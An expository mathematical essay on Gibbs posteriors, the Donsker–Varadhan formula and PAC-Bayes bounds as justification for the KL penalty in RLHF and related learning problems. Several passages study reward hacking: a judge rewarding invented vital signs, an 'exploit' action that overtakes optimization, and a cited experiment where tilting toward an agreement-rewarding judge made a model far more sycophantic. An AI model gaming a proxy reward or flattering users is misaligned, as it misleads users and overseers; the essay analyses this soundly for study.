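# PAC-Bayes Bounds and the Gibbs Posterior as a Case for KL-Penalized Choice

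## What KL-penalized choice is and the formula behind it

In KL-penalized choice, the chooser picks actions to maximize expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a distribution fixed in advance. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The exact solution is the Gibbs distribution, whose form is familiar from thermodynamics. Statisticians use the objective to choose among predictors, and AI developers use it to train language models.

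In most applications the chooser cannot see the reward that matters, the true reward r\*, and uses a measurable proxy reward, r̂, in its place. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that drafts clinical notes. The true reward is a physician's review, which is too expensive to obtain for every draft, so developers train against the score of a second language model acting as judge. In one of the paper's experiments, the judge's rubric gives credit for documented vital signs, and notes that invent plausible vital signs score well. For any action a, the proxy's overestimate is e(a) = r̂(a) − r\*(a).

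The chooser also has a prior or reference distribution π over actions, and pays for leaving it. Writing ρ for the distribution actually chosen and E_ρ for an average under it, the objective is to maximize

E_ρ[r̂] − KL(ρ‖π)/λ

where λ, the inverse temperature, is a positive number that sets the weight on reward. A larger λ makes the penalty cheaper and the optimization harder.

### Where the objective appears

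In statistical learning, the "action" is a predictor, such as one setting of a neural network's weights. The learner wants to minimize population risk, the average loss on fresh data, but can compute only the empirical risk, the average loss on the training examples. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) calls the empirical risk a computable proxy for the population risk, so here r̂ is minus the empirical risk and r\* is minus the population risk. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) defines the Gibbs posterior as the distribution over predictors that minimizes average empirical risk plus KL(ρ‖π)/λ, which is the objective above with its sign reversed. Researchers study it because it also minimizes a PAC-Bayes bound, a high-probability guarantee on average population risk.

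The objective is also used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people which of several responses is best, fit a reward model to the answers, and train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this with a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful style. They subtracted from the reward model's score a term whose average is proportional to the KL divergence of the trained model from the pretrained one. Here an action is a whole response, π is the reference model's distribution over responses to a given prompt, and each prompt has its own solution. Papers on RLHF usually put a coefficient β in front of the KL term, so β equals 1/λ, though Dandapanthula and colleagues use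 β for λ.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls the optimum of the RLHF objective a Gibbs posterior, with the reference model as prior. The name is algebraically exact, but it is less clear whether the argument for the KL penalty in statistical learning still holds when the proxy is a reward model with systematic errors. In statistical learning, the proxy is the empirical risk, an average over randomly drawn examples that equals the true risk in expectation for any predictor fixed beforehand. A reward model can be wrong about the same response, in the same direction, every time.

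### KL divergence, density ratios and tilting

The density ratio ρ(a)/π(a) is the number of times more probable an action is under the chosen distribution than under the prior. KL divergence is the average, under ρ, of the logarithm of that ratio:

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(a)·log(ρ(a)/π(a))

with the sum running over all actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A chooser who always takes one action whose prior probability is p pays log(1/p): about 2.3 nats if p is one in ten, and about 9.2 nats if p is one in ten thousand. So making an action a thousand times rarer to begin with adds only 6.9 nats to the price of choosing it every time.

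The KL penalty is asymmetric in ρ and π. Because it averages over actions drawn from ρ, dropping an action adds little to it. If ρ drops an action with prior probability 0.1 and keeps the rest in proportion, the penalty is about 0.1 nats. If ρ adds an action that π rules out, the penalty is infinite. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that neural language models seldom give any string a probability of exactly zero, although the probability of a long response can be astronomically small.

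The proof below uses only the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when ρ and π agree everywhere. The average under ρ of log(π/ρ) is −KL(ρ‖π). Because log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, this average is at most the average under ρ of π/ρ − 1, which is at most zero.

Exponential tilting means multiplying each prior probability by the exponential of a score h and then rescaling so that the total is one:

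π_h(a) = π(a)·exp(h(a))/Z, where Z = E_π[exp(h)]

### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

For any bounded score h,

log E_π[exp(h)] = max over ρ of { E_ρ[h] − KL(ρ‖π) }

and the tilted distribution π_h attains the maximum. Alquier credits the case of finitely many actions to Kullback and the general case to Donsker and Varadhan. In thermodynamics, as *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) notes, the same statement goes by the name of the Gibbs variational principle.

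To prove it, take any ρ and compute its divergence from the tilted distribution. By the definition of π_h,

log(ρ/π_h) = log(ρ/π) − h + log Z

Averaging both sides under ρ gives KL(ρ‖π_h) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ[h] + log Z, which rearranges to

E_ρ[h] − KL(ρ‖π) = log Z − KL(ρ‖π_h)

log Z does not depend on ρ, and the last term subtracts a quantity that is never negative and is zero only when ρ = π_h. So the left side is at most log Z, and only ρ = π_h reaches that value.

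For KL-penalized choice, put h = λr̂ and divide through by λ:

E_ρ[r̂] − KL(ρ‖π)/λ = (1/λ)·log E_π[exp(λr̂)] − KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ

where ρ_λ is the Gibbs distribution, proportional to π·exp(λr̂). It is the unique maximizer, and any other choice falls short by exactly its own divergence from ρ_λ, divided by λ.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cap the KL divergence at K instead of penalizing it, and maximize the proxy reward within that limit. The same family of distributions solves this problem. If some ρ had a higher average proxy reward than ρ_λ and no greater divergence from π, it would beat ρ_λ on the penalized objective, which the identity rules out. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty during some training runs to hit a target divergence.

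The formula is also useful as an inequality. Since the maximum is at least as large as the value at any particular ρ,

E_ρ[h] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + log E_π[exp(h)]

This change-of-measure inequality bounds an average under the chosen distribution by a quantity computed under the prior plus the divergence between the two distributions. Aouad and colleagues use it to bound the expected reward gain when the divergence is at most K. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy (the distribution π) picks responses without regard to reward. They set h to t times the difference between the reward and its mean, for some positive t. The logarithmic term is then at most t²σ²/2, so the expected gain over the reference is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes this bound σ√(2K), so doubling it requires four times the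 divergence. This is only an upper bound, and a policy trained on a bad proxy may gain far less.

Language-model developers approximate the maximizer ρ_λ step by step with training algorithms rather than computing it by listing every possible response. Fan notes that the equivalence concerns the target, not what a given training run reaches. Dandapanthula and colleagues likewise adopt the exact tilt as a simplifying assumption. This assumption helps in judging whether the penalty is justified, because it separates the consequences of the objective from failures of the training algorithm.

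### Weak and strong optimization

The effect of λ is easiest to read from the odds between two actions:

ρ_λ(a)/ρ_λ(b) = [π(a)/π(b)]·exp(λ·(r̂(a) − r̂(b)))

Only differences in proxy reward matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, but multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. A value of λ therefore means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs.

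As λ approaches zero, the exponential factor approaches one and ρ_λ approaches the prior. As λ grows without limit, ρ_λ concentrates on the action with the highest proxy reward among those with nonzero probability under π, and tied actions keep their prior proportions. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the optimal policy for a language model trained without a penalty emits only its top-scoring text, which they call distribution collapse. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Collapse is therefore a separate problem from proxy error, and a penalty that fixes one may not fix the other.

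Between the limits, differentiating ρ_λ with respect to λ shows how the average rewards change as optimization gets harder. The average proxy reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of r̂ under ρ_λ, which is never negative, so harder optimization never lowers the average proxy reward. The average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of r\* and r̂ under ρ_λ, which can be negative. This covariance depends on the current tilted distribution, and a proxy that tracks the true reward well on ordinary actions can stop tracking it on the actions that the tilt makes more likely.

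For small λ, the gain in proxy reward is roughly λV, where V is the variance of r̂ under the prior, and the divergence is roughly λ²V/2. The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention that researchers had seen roughly this pattern in RLHF training runs, which their own account did not explain. This small-λ approximation explains the pattern at least near the start of optimization, provided the run stays close to the exact solution.

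### A three-action example

Suppose a chooser has three actions. The proxy is exactly right about two of them and badly wrong about the third, which has very low probability under the prior. The last two columns show the Gibbs distribution at two settings of λ.

| Action | Prior π | Proxy r̂ | True r\* | Gibbs, λ = 10 | Gibbs, λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.001 |
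| Excellent | 0.0999 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.687 | 0.712 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.287 |

At λ = 10 the unnormalized weights are 0.9·e⁵ ≈ 133.6, 0.0999·e⁸ ≈ 297.8 and 0.0001·e¹⁰ ≈ 2.2. Dividing each by their sum gives the column in the table. The exploit has about a 0.5% chance, and the average true reward is about 0.70, up from 0.53 under the prior. The policy's KL divergence from π is about 1.0 nat. The penalty seems to work here, since most of the weight has moved from the ordinary action to the excellent one and the exploit remains rare.

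At λ = 30 the exploit's share is about 29%. Average proxy reward has risen to 0.86, while average true reward has fallen to 0.57. The divergence from the prior is about 3.7 nats. Subtracting the objective's penalty of 1/30 per nat from the average true reward leaves about 0.45, compared with 0.53 for the unchanged prior.

In the odds formula, the prior odds of the exploit relative to the excellent action are 1 to 999. The exploit's advantage of 0.2 in proxy reward multiplies those odds by e^(0.2λ), which is about 7 at λ = 10 and about 400 at λ = 30. The two actions are equally likely at λ ≈ 34.5, and by λ = 50 the exploit has about 96% of the probability. True reward peaks at about 0.76 near λ = 17, where the covariance between r\* and r̂ passes through zero. A chooser who sees only r̂ can't detect this peak, because the proxy score keeps rising.

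Sampling from the prior would be unlikely to reveal the problem either. The average overestimate under π is 0.0001, and checking the true reward of a thousand random draws would have less than a one-in-ten chance of finding the exploit. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a more general case, with one good output and many rare bad ones that the proxy overrates. The proxy's average error under the base model is small whenever the bad outputs are rare, yet the tilted distribution concentrates on them as λ increases. They also computed an exact tilt for a real language model answering trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before tilting and 37.7% of the time after it was tilted, at an inverse temperature of 4, toward a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. They had prompted the judge to prefer agreement, so the result illustrates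 the mechanism but does not estimate how often real judges fail this way.

The three-action numbers are invented too, and different numbers would shift the peak or remove it. If the exploit's proxy reward were 0.7, the excellent action would have the highest probability at every large λ, and the penalty would hardly matter. If the exploit's prior probability were 0.01, a hundred times higher, the exploit would already have about a third of the probability at λ = 10.

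### What the formula leaves open

So far we have only an identity, which shows that ρ_λ maximizes E_ρ[r̂] − KL(ρ‖π)/λ however good or bad r̂ is. *InFlow* (2026), on planning seasonal energy storage, uses the same formula twice, once to optimize the planner's controls and once to guard against errors in the planner's model. Because the identity is so general, it gives no reason to adopt the objective in any particular case.

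Any distribution ρ that gives positive probability to the same actions as π is the Gibbs distribution for the proxy reward (1/λ)·log(ρ/π). Zhao shows how direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, uses this way of deriving a reward from a policy. It also means that every such policy, including a disastrous one, is the optimal KL-penalized choice for some proxy, so being a Gibbs distribution does not show that a policy is good. Replacing KL with another measure of departure from π would also lead to an optimum, which would solve its own problem just as well.

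So the reason for using the penalty has to come from outside the formula. Ziegler and colleagues gave several. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the output varied. It stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, since people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists similar reasons: preventing the model from gaming the reward, keeping responses diverse, and making the optimization problem well posed.

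Most of these reasons would also apply to a perfect reward. Only the hope of staying where the reward model is valid concerns a flawed proxy, and it depends on errors being small, or at least rare enough, close to π. In the three-action example, that hope is met at 1.0 nat but not at 3.7, and the objective contains nothing that identifies where the change occurs.

Korbak and colleagues, who wrote that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood", proposed a more principled reason for it. They treated the reference model as a Bayesian prior and exp(λr̂) as the evidence from the reward, which makes ρ_λ the posterior. The KL term thus turns reward maximization into inference. This explains why the trained model should remain a varied distribution and not collapse onto one text. But it assumes that exponentiating the reward is the right way to turn it into evidence, which Korbak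 and colleagues called the standard approach while allowing that there are others. They also took the reward model as given, and acknowledged that it is always a proxy that optimization can exploit. If r̂ is confidently wrong about an action, the posterior incorporates the error like any other evidence.

The other candidates are theorems whose conclusions are about the true reward or the true cost. One is the PAC-Bayes bound that the Gibbs posterior minimizes, which comes from learning theory. Another comes from distributionally robust optimization, which plans for the worst distribution within some distance of a nominal one and connects a KL penalty to protection against bad cases. The third concerns the quantilizer, a rule that samples at random from the prior's best-scoring actions. Its expected cost is limited because no action can become more than a fixed number of times likelier than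 it was under π. Each theorem needs an assumption about how r̂ goes wrong or how safe π is, and the assumption about r̂ is most explicit in the PAC-Bayes argument.

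## The PAC-Bayes argument for the Gibbs posterior

PAC-Bayes theorems assume that the proxy is noisy but right on average. To apply one to the choice of actions, suppose a chooser tests every plan on a list of candidates in the same n situations, picked independently at random from those the chosen plan will face. Each test yields a reward between 0 and C. A plan's proxy reward r̂(a) is its average over the n tests, and its true reward r\*(a) is the average it would earn over all the situations it might face. The theorems below are the textbook ones for predictors, with signs reversed because they use rewards instead of losses.

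For every plan, the overestimate e(a) = r̂(a) − r\*(a) averages to zero over repeated draws of the situations. But the chooser sees only one draw and uses it both to pick a plan and to judge how good it is.

### Why the best score misleads

If the chooser settles on a plan before the tests, its score is a fair guide. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

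r\*(a) ≥ r̂(a) − C·√(log(1/ε)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, 200 tests and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is about 0.087.

This guarantee no longer applies if the chooser picks the plan because of its score. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, points out that a fixed rule's true error rate is the expectation of its empirical error rate, but that this no longer holds when the rule depends on the sample. If 1,000 plans each succeed in half of all situations, independently of one another, then over 200 tests each plan's score has a standard deviation of about 0.035, and the best score will typically be about 0.61. One of these plans, fixed beforehand, would score that high only about once in a thousand times.

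The simplest repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of M things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of M plans gets a failure probability of ε/M, then with probability at least 1 − ε every plan satisfies

r\*(a) ≥ r̂(a) − C·√(log(M/ε)/(2n))

and so does whichever plan scored highest. With 1,000 plans the margin rises from 0.087 to 0.157, which is enough to cover the lucky winner above. Alquier describes log M as the price of learning which of M predictors is best. It is a low price for long lists, since a million plans would need a margin of only 0.205. But the union bound charges every plan the same amount, however plausible it was beforehand, and it gives nothing at all for an infinite set of plans.

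### Catoni's bound

PAC-Bayes bounds replace log M with a price that depends on the prior. Fix a prior π over the plans and a value of λ before the tests. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, every distribution ρ over plans satisfies

E_ρ[r\*] ≥ E_ρ[r̂] − KL(ρ‖π)/λ − λC²/(8n) − log(1/ε)/λ

This version comes from an early preprint by Catoni, and the proof here follows Alquier's.

Start with a single plan a. Hoeffding's inequality has an exponential form,

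E_S[exp(λe(a))] ≤ exp(λ²C²/(8n))

where E_S averages over random draws of the n situations. This step needs the tests to be independent, bounded and right on average. A proxy that overrated the plan in every draw would break it.

Next, average both sides over the prior. The right side is the same for every plan, so it does not change:

E_π E_S[exp(λe)] ≤ exp(λ²C²/(8n))

Because π does not depend on the test results, the two averages can trade places:

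E_S E_π[exp(λe)] ≤ exp(λ²C²/(8n))

A chooser who designed π after looking at the scores could not make this exchange. The inner average is now a single random number, which one draw of the situations determines. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, with h = λe, turns it into the exponential of a maximum:

E_S[exp(max over ρ of {λE_ρ[e] − KL(ρ‖π)})] ≤ exp(λ²C²/(8n))

The last step is Markov's inequality: a nonnegative random quantity exceeds 1/ε times its average with probability at most ε. So, with probability at least 1 − ε,

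max over ρ of {λE_ρ[e] − KL(ρ‖π)} ≤ λ²C²/(8n) + log(1/ε)

Dividing by λ and writing e as r̂ − r\* gives the bound.

Since the maximum is over every ρ, the bound holds even for a distribution that the chooser designs after seeing all the scores. The union bound gives this kind of guarantee by controlling M events separately, while Catoni's proof controls one number, the prior average of exp(λe), and uses the formula to extend that control to every ρ at once.

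### The Gibbs posterior has the best guarantee

Only two terms on the right side of the bound depend on ρ, and their sum, E_ρ[r̂] − KL(ρ‖π)/λ, is the objective of KL-penalized choice. The Gibbs posterior ρ_λ maximizes this objective, so it has the highest guaranteed true reward. For plans tested in this way, the theorem directly supports KL-penalized choice of actions.

The first term, E_ρ[r̂], is the average score, which the chooser can compute. The term KL(ρ‖π)/λ is the penalty for letting the scores influence the choice. It is zero for a chooser who ignores them and draws from π, and log(1/π(a))/λ for one who always takes plan a. The term λC²/(8n) allows for noise in the tests. It grows with λ and shrinks as the chooser runs more tests. The term log(1/ε)/λ grows as the chooser requires more confidence that the bound holds.

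The derivation does not assume that the plans π favors are better, or that unfamiliar plans are dangerous. If π gives good plans low probability, the bound still holds, but favoring those plans incurs a large KL penalty. The KL term limits how much luck could have influenced the choice, which is a different purpose from keeping a policy where its reward model is valid.

The bound concerns the average over draws from ρ, but a chooser usually carries out only one plan. Alquier gives a version for a single draw. With probability at least 1 − ε over both the tests and the draw, the drawn plan satisfies the same inequality with r̂(a) in place of the average score and log(ρ(a)/π(a)) in place of the KL divergence. The deduction is therefore larger for a plan that the scores have made much more probable than it was under π.

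### A worked example with 1,000 plans

Take 1,000 plans, a uniform prior, rewards between 0 and 1, 200 tests and a failure probability of 5%. The Gibbs posterior's guarantee is at least as good as the guarantee for any other distribution, including one that always takes the top-scoring plan. The divergence of that distribution from the uniform prior is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. So, with probability at least 95%, the average true reward under the Gibbs posterior is at least the top score minus

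λ/(8n) + log(M/ε)/λ

The first part rises with λ and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = √(8n·log(M/ε)), or the same divided by C for rewards between 0 and C. Here that is about 126. Each part then equals about 0.079, and the total margin is about 0.157. If the best plan scored 0.80, the chooser could count on an average true reward of about 0.64. (Alquier's tutorial prints this λ with the logarithm in the denominator. That would give a λ of about 13 and a margin of 0.79, which is far too large to be useful.)

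At λ = 126 the penalty is mild, so the Gibbs chooser is close to a plain maximizer that breaks near-ties at random. A plan that scores 0.05 higher than another is about 540 times more likely to be chosen, and one that scores 0.01 higher is 3.5 times more likely.

With more tests the two become closer still, because the best λ grows as the square root of n:

| Tests n | Best λ | Margin | Price of 5 nats of divergence |
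|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 126 | 0.157 | 0.040 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| 20,000 | 1,259 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

As the tests accumulate, the noise shrinks, and so does the reason for a penalty. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (2026) uses the same scaling, setting λ to the square root of the number of observations, divided by a constant and a power of that number's logarithm. The argument therefore supports a penalty of a particular size, fixed by the range of the rewards, the number of tests, the prior and the required confidence. It does not support holding λ constant as evidence accumulates. Nor does it support choosing λ to hit a target divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some RLHF runs, unless the target comes from a similar calculation.

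The bound holds only for a value of λ fixed before the tests. In the uniform example the best λ doesn't depend on the data, but in general it depends on the divergence of the distribution that the chooser ends up with. The chooser can instead list k candidate values in advance and apply a union bound, which replaces log(1/ε) with log(k/ε). If the candidates are powers of e up to n, there are only about log n of them, so this loosens the bound very little. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a version of another of Catoni's bounds that holds for all values of λ simultaneously and adds about half of log n to the divergence. With this version, the chooser can update the distribution and λ in turn after seeing the data, and the best distribution is still a Gibbs posterior.

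### How the argument developed

The phrase "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, describes guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999. McAllester's bound has no λ, and its margin is roughly the square root of the divergence divided by 2n, plus logarithmic terms.

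Matthias Seeger and John Langford then found a tighter bound for rewards between 0 and 1. They measured the gap between the observed and true error rates by the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads at those rates. This helps most when the observed error is close to zero. Suppose one of the 1,000 plans earns full reward in all 200 tests. Catoni's bound, as used above, guarantees a true reward of at least 0.843, while the Seeger–Langford bound, in the improved version that Alquier presents, guarantees at least 0.936.

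Catoni developed the connection with physics. The 2007 monograph describes a set of classification rules the way statistical mechanics describes a system of particles, and shows that Gibbs measures minimize average loss under a limit on entropy. Catoni also proved the first PAC-Bayes oracle bounds, which compare a method with the best choice that full knowledge would allow. Other fields use the same distribution for their own reasons. Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, mention econometrics, where it avoids a difficult maximization, and Bayesian decision theory, where it supplies a posterior when nobody has specified a likelihood.

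*From PAC-Bayes Bounds to KL Regularization* (Germain et al., 2009) makes the link to penalized learning explicit by deriving training objectives with a KL penalty from a PAC-Bayes bound. It also shows that a relaxed form of that penalty leads to familiar methods such as ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of a model's coefficients. The theory thus gives a reason for penalties that practitioners already used.

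*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) later connected this argument to Bayesian inference by taking the loss to be the negative log of the probability a model gives to each observation. With λ = n, the exponential of λr̂ is then exactly the likelihood of the data, and the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Minimizing the PAC-Bayes bound is the same as maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior, which Bayesians use to compare models. Korbak and colleagues proposed viewing reward as evidence in RLHF, and in this case that view needs no convention about how to exponentiate the reward.

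But for bounded rewards, λ = n is much larger than the bound justifies. The noise term λC²/(8n) becomes C²/8, which does not shrink with more data. Germain and colleagues noted a similar constant gap in their own bounds and showed that setting λ = √n removes it. However, in their test on synthetic regression data, the bound with λ = √n gave good guarantees only above about 100,000 examples.

For many years the bounds were too loose to be informative about large models. Alquier illustrates this with a small neural network that has about a million weights, each either +1 or −1, and 10,000 training images. With a uniform prior over the possible networks, the bound on the error rate is well above 1, and therefore uninformative. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained bounds between 0.16 and 0.22 for networks that classify handwritten digits, whose actual error was about 0.03.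 They optimized a Gaussian distribution over the weights to make the bound small, and centered the prior on the network's random starting point. Later work brought the bound down to 0.0279 for networks with a test error of about 0.02, partly by using some of the data to build the prior and the rest to evaluate the bound.

### The plain maximizer has the same bound

The 1,000-plan calculation is hard to use as an argument for the Gibbs posterior, because Catoni's bound holds for every distribution, including the one that always takes the top-scoring plan. That distribution has a KL divergence of log M from a uniform prior, and its guarantee is the top score minus 0.157. The union bound gave the same figure without any prior or penalty. Alquier notes that in the finite case with a uniform prior, the Gibbs posterior satisfies the same bound as the rule that minimizes empirical risk.

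The maximizer even has a practical advantage, because λ is only a tool for proving its guarantee and can be set to make that guarantee as strong as possible without changing what the maximizer does. The Gibbs posterior's behavior depends on λ, and Alquier warns that when the bound is loose, the λ that minimizes it will probably perform poorly in practice.

A chooser can also overestimate a plan without choosing badly. In the example of 1,000 equally good plans, the maximizer overrates its choice by about 0.11 but loses nothing, because no better plan was available. More generally, if nothing distinguishes the plans beforehand and each test is an independent success or failure, the plan with the most successes also has the highest expected true reward, given the results. Randomizing among lower-scoring plans can only reduce that expectation. In this case the chooser needs a discount on the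 winning score, which the union bound supplies.

The form of the penalty also depends partly on the method of proof. Any bound that improves with a higher average score and worsens with KL divergence is optimized by a Gibbs distribution, because these distributions have the highest average score for a given divergence. This includes McAllester's bound and the Seeger–Langford bound, although the value of λ then depends on the data. But KL divergence entered Catoni's proof through the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and other change-of-measure inequalities lead to other divergences and other optimal distributions. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also cite cases in which an algorithm generalizes well even though its KL divergence from the prior is so large that the KL bound is vacuous. The claim that the Gibbs posterior has the best guarantee is therefore relative to one family of bounds.

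### What the Gibbs posterior gains

The tie with the maximizer came from a simplification. The calculation for the Gibbs posterior replaced its own guarantee with the weaker one for a single plan. Before the simplification, the first two terms of its bound add up to

(1/λ)·log E_π[exp(λr̂)]

which depends on how much prior probability lies on high-scoring plans. If ten of the 1,000 plans tie for the top score and the rest are far behind, the Gibbs posterior spreads itself over the ten and pays log 100 where the maximizer pays log 1,000. At λ = 126 this reduces the margin from 0.157 to about 0.139. If a tenth of a million plans were equally good, the price would be only log 10, however long the rest of the list.

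This matters more for large models than for short lists. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) contrasts worst-case guarantees for empirical risk minimization, which must cover the whole parameter space, with Gibbs posteriors in models that have more parameters than the data can determine, where generalization depends on the shape of the low-risk region rather than the size of the whole space. Such models can fit even random labels perfectly, so low training error alone is little evidence that they generalize. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) derives bounds for the Gibbs posterior in this setting from quantities measured on the training data. On three standard image datasets, the bounds were close to the test error when the labels were real and still held when they were random.

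A nonuniform prior separates the two rules further. Suppose ten established plans share half of the prior probability and 990 untried ones share the other half. At λ = 126, the penalty for choosing a plan with certainty is about 0.024 if it is established and 0.060 if it is untried. An untried plan therefore needs a score about 0.037 higher to have the better guarantee. The plain maximizer leaves out this penalty, so it may select a plan with a weaker guarantee than its rival. The chooser could fix this without randomizing by picking the plan with the highest value of r̂(a) − log(1/π(a))/λ. The resulting guarantee is weaker than the Gibbs posterior's only by the amount the chooser would gain from spreading the choice across plans.

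This kind of guarantee requires randomizing when there are infinitely many plans. Suppose d continuous settings describe a plan and the prior is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each direction. Any single plan has prior probability zero, so choosing it for certain gives an infinite KL divergence from the prior. Alquier instead centers a narrow Gaussian on the favored plan, with standard deviation σ/√n. Its KL divergence from the prior is at most (d/2)·log n nats, plus a term that grows with the plan's distance from the center of the prior. With ten settings and 200 tests, the first term is about 26 nats. If small changes to the settings change the reward only slightly, a plan near the favored one earns nearly the same reward.

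This is still not an argument for the Gibbs posterior in particular. A Gaussian fitted to the bound has the same guarantee in Alquier's example, and Alquier and colleagues prove more generally that such approximations often improve with n at the same rate as the exact Gibbs posterior. They are useful because the exact distribution is often too slow to sample from. The plain maximizer also has guarantees for many infinite classes, which come from a separate theory that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began around 1970.

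A different worry is that a method with the best lower bound might still choose poorly, if the bound itself is weak. Oracle bounds address this by comparing the chosen plan with the truly best one. For the Gibbs posterior, averaging over both the tests and the draw, Alquier proves

E[r\*] ≥ max over ρ of {E_ρ[r\*] − KL(ρ‖π)/λ} − λC²/(8n)

This inequality has true reward on both sides. With 1,000 plans, a uniform prior, 200 tests and λ = 105, it guarantees that the chooser's true reward is on average within 0.131 of the best plan's. The same guarantee holds for the maximizer, because its expected score is at least the best plan's true reward, and its expected overestimate is at most the expected largest error among the M plans, which is also at most C·√(log M/(2n)).

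Oracle bounds can also change the recommended λ. If at least one plan earns full reward in every situation, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, Alquier's faster bound applies with λ = n/2. The expected shortfall is then at most 4·log(M)/n. This doesn't improve on the general bound at 200 tests, but at 2,000 tests it gives 0.014 instead of 0.042. The penalty also shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Similar fast rates exist for the plain maximizer, so the faster bound supports a larger λ but doesn't favor the Gibbs posterior over the maximizer.

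The clearest advantage comes from results that are specific to the Gibbs posterior. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, found an exact formula for its expected overestimate:

E[r̂ − r\*] = I(A; S)/λ

Here A is the chosen plan, S is the set of test results, and I measures how strongly the choice depends on the results. The measure I is the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the actual joint distribution of A and S and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The proof uses the logarithm of the Gibbs probability, which is λr̂ plus a term from the prior and a term from the normalization. Comparing real pairs of plans and test results with pairs in which the plan was chosen using a separate set of tests cancels both terms and leaves λ times the average overestimate.

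Since I is never negative, a Gibbs chooser's scores are never too low on average. The identity holds even if the tests are not independent of one another, provided that r\* is the expected value of r̂ for every plan. Aminian and colleagues show that if the tests are independent and the rewards lie between 0 and C, the expected overestimate is at most λC²/(2n), however many plans there are. With C = 1, λ = 20 and 200 tests, the limit is 0.05. The plain maximizer has no such limit, because its overestimate can keep growing as plans are added.

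At large λ the limit is less useful. At λ = 126 it is 0.315, twice the margin from the earlier calculation, and it grows without end as λ increases, although the real overestimate cannot exceed C. Aminian and colleagues work out an example in which the exact value is available at every λ. The learner estimates the mean of a d-dimensional quantity whose variance in each direction is v, using squared error as the loss and a Gaussian prior of variance s. The expected gap between true and empirical loss is

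(2dv/n)·s/(s + 1/(2λ))

Without a penalty, the gap is 2dv/n. When s = 1, the penalty halves the gap at λ = 1/2 but removes only about 1% of it at λ = 50.

A small λ keeps the score's expected overestimate low but may leave good plans unused. Suppose one plan in a million scores 0.3 higher than the others, which are all tied. Under a uniform prior and λ = 20, the Gibbs chooser picks it about once in 2,500 draws. An even chance of picking it requires a λ of about 46, which raises the limit on the expected overestimate to 0.115. Running more tests eases this trade-off because it reduces the overestimate at any given λ.

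So far the chooser has been able to test every plan in every sampled situation. But records of past decisions include only the reward of the action that someone took.

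## Penalizing departure from the policy that logged the data

A streaming service has records of what its recommendation system showed and how viewers responded. Each record holds a context x (what the system knew about the viewer), the action a that the system took, and the reward r that followed. It doesn't include the rewards for films the system could have shown instead. Researchers call such records logged bandit data, after slot machines, because a gambler learns the payout only of the machine they play. The logging policy π(a|x) is the probability that the current system takes action a in context x. The service wants to use the log to find a new policy, ρ(a|x), that earns more reward, and to have good reason to expect that improvement before deploying the policy.

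PAC-Bayes bounds also apply here, and the natural prior is the logging policy. The resulting theorems penalize a new policy for departing from the one it replaces. This penalty is closer to the one in RLHF than anything in the theory of predictors. For now, we assume that the logged reward is the true reward.

### Reweighting old records

The standard estimate of a new policy's reward is inverse propensity scoring (IPS). It weights each logged reward by how much more likely the new policy was to take the logged action:

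r̂(ρ) = (1/n)·Σ r_i·ρ(a_i|x_i)/π(a_i|x_i)

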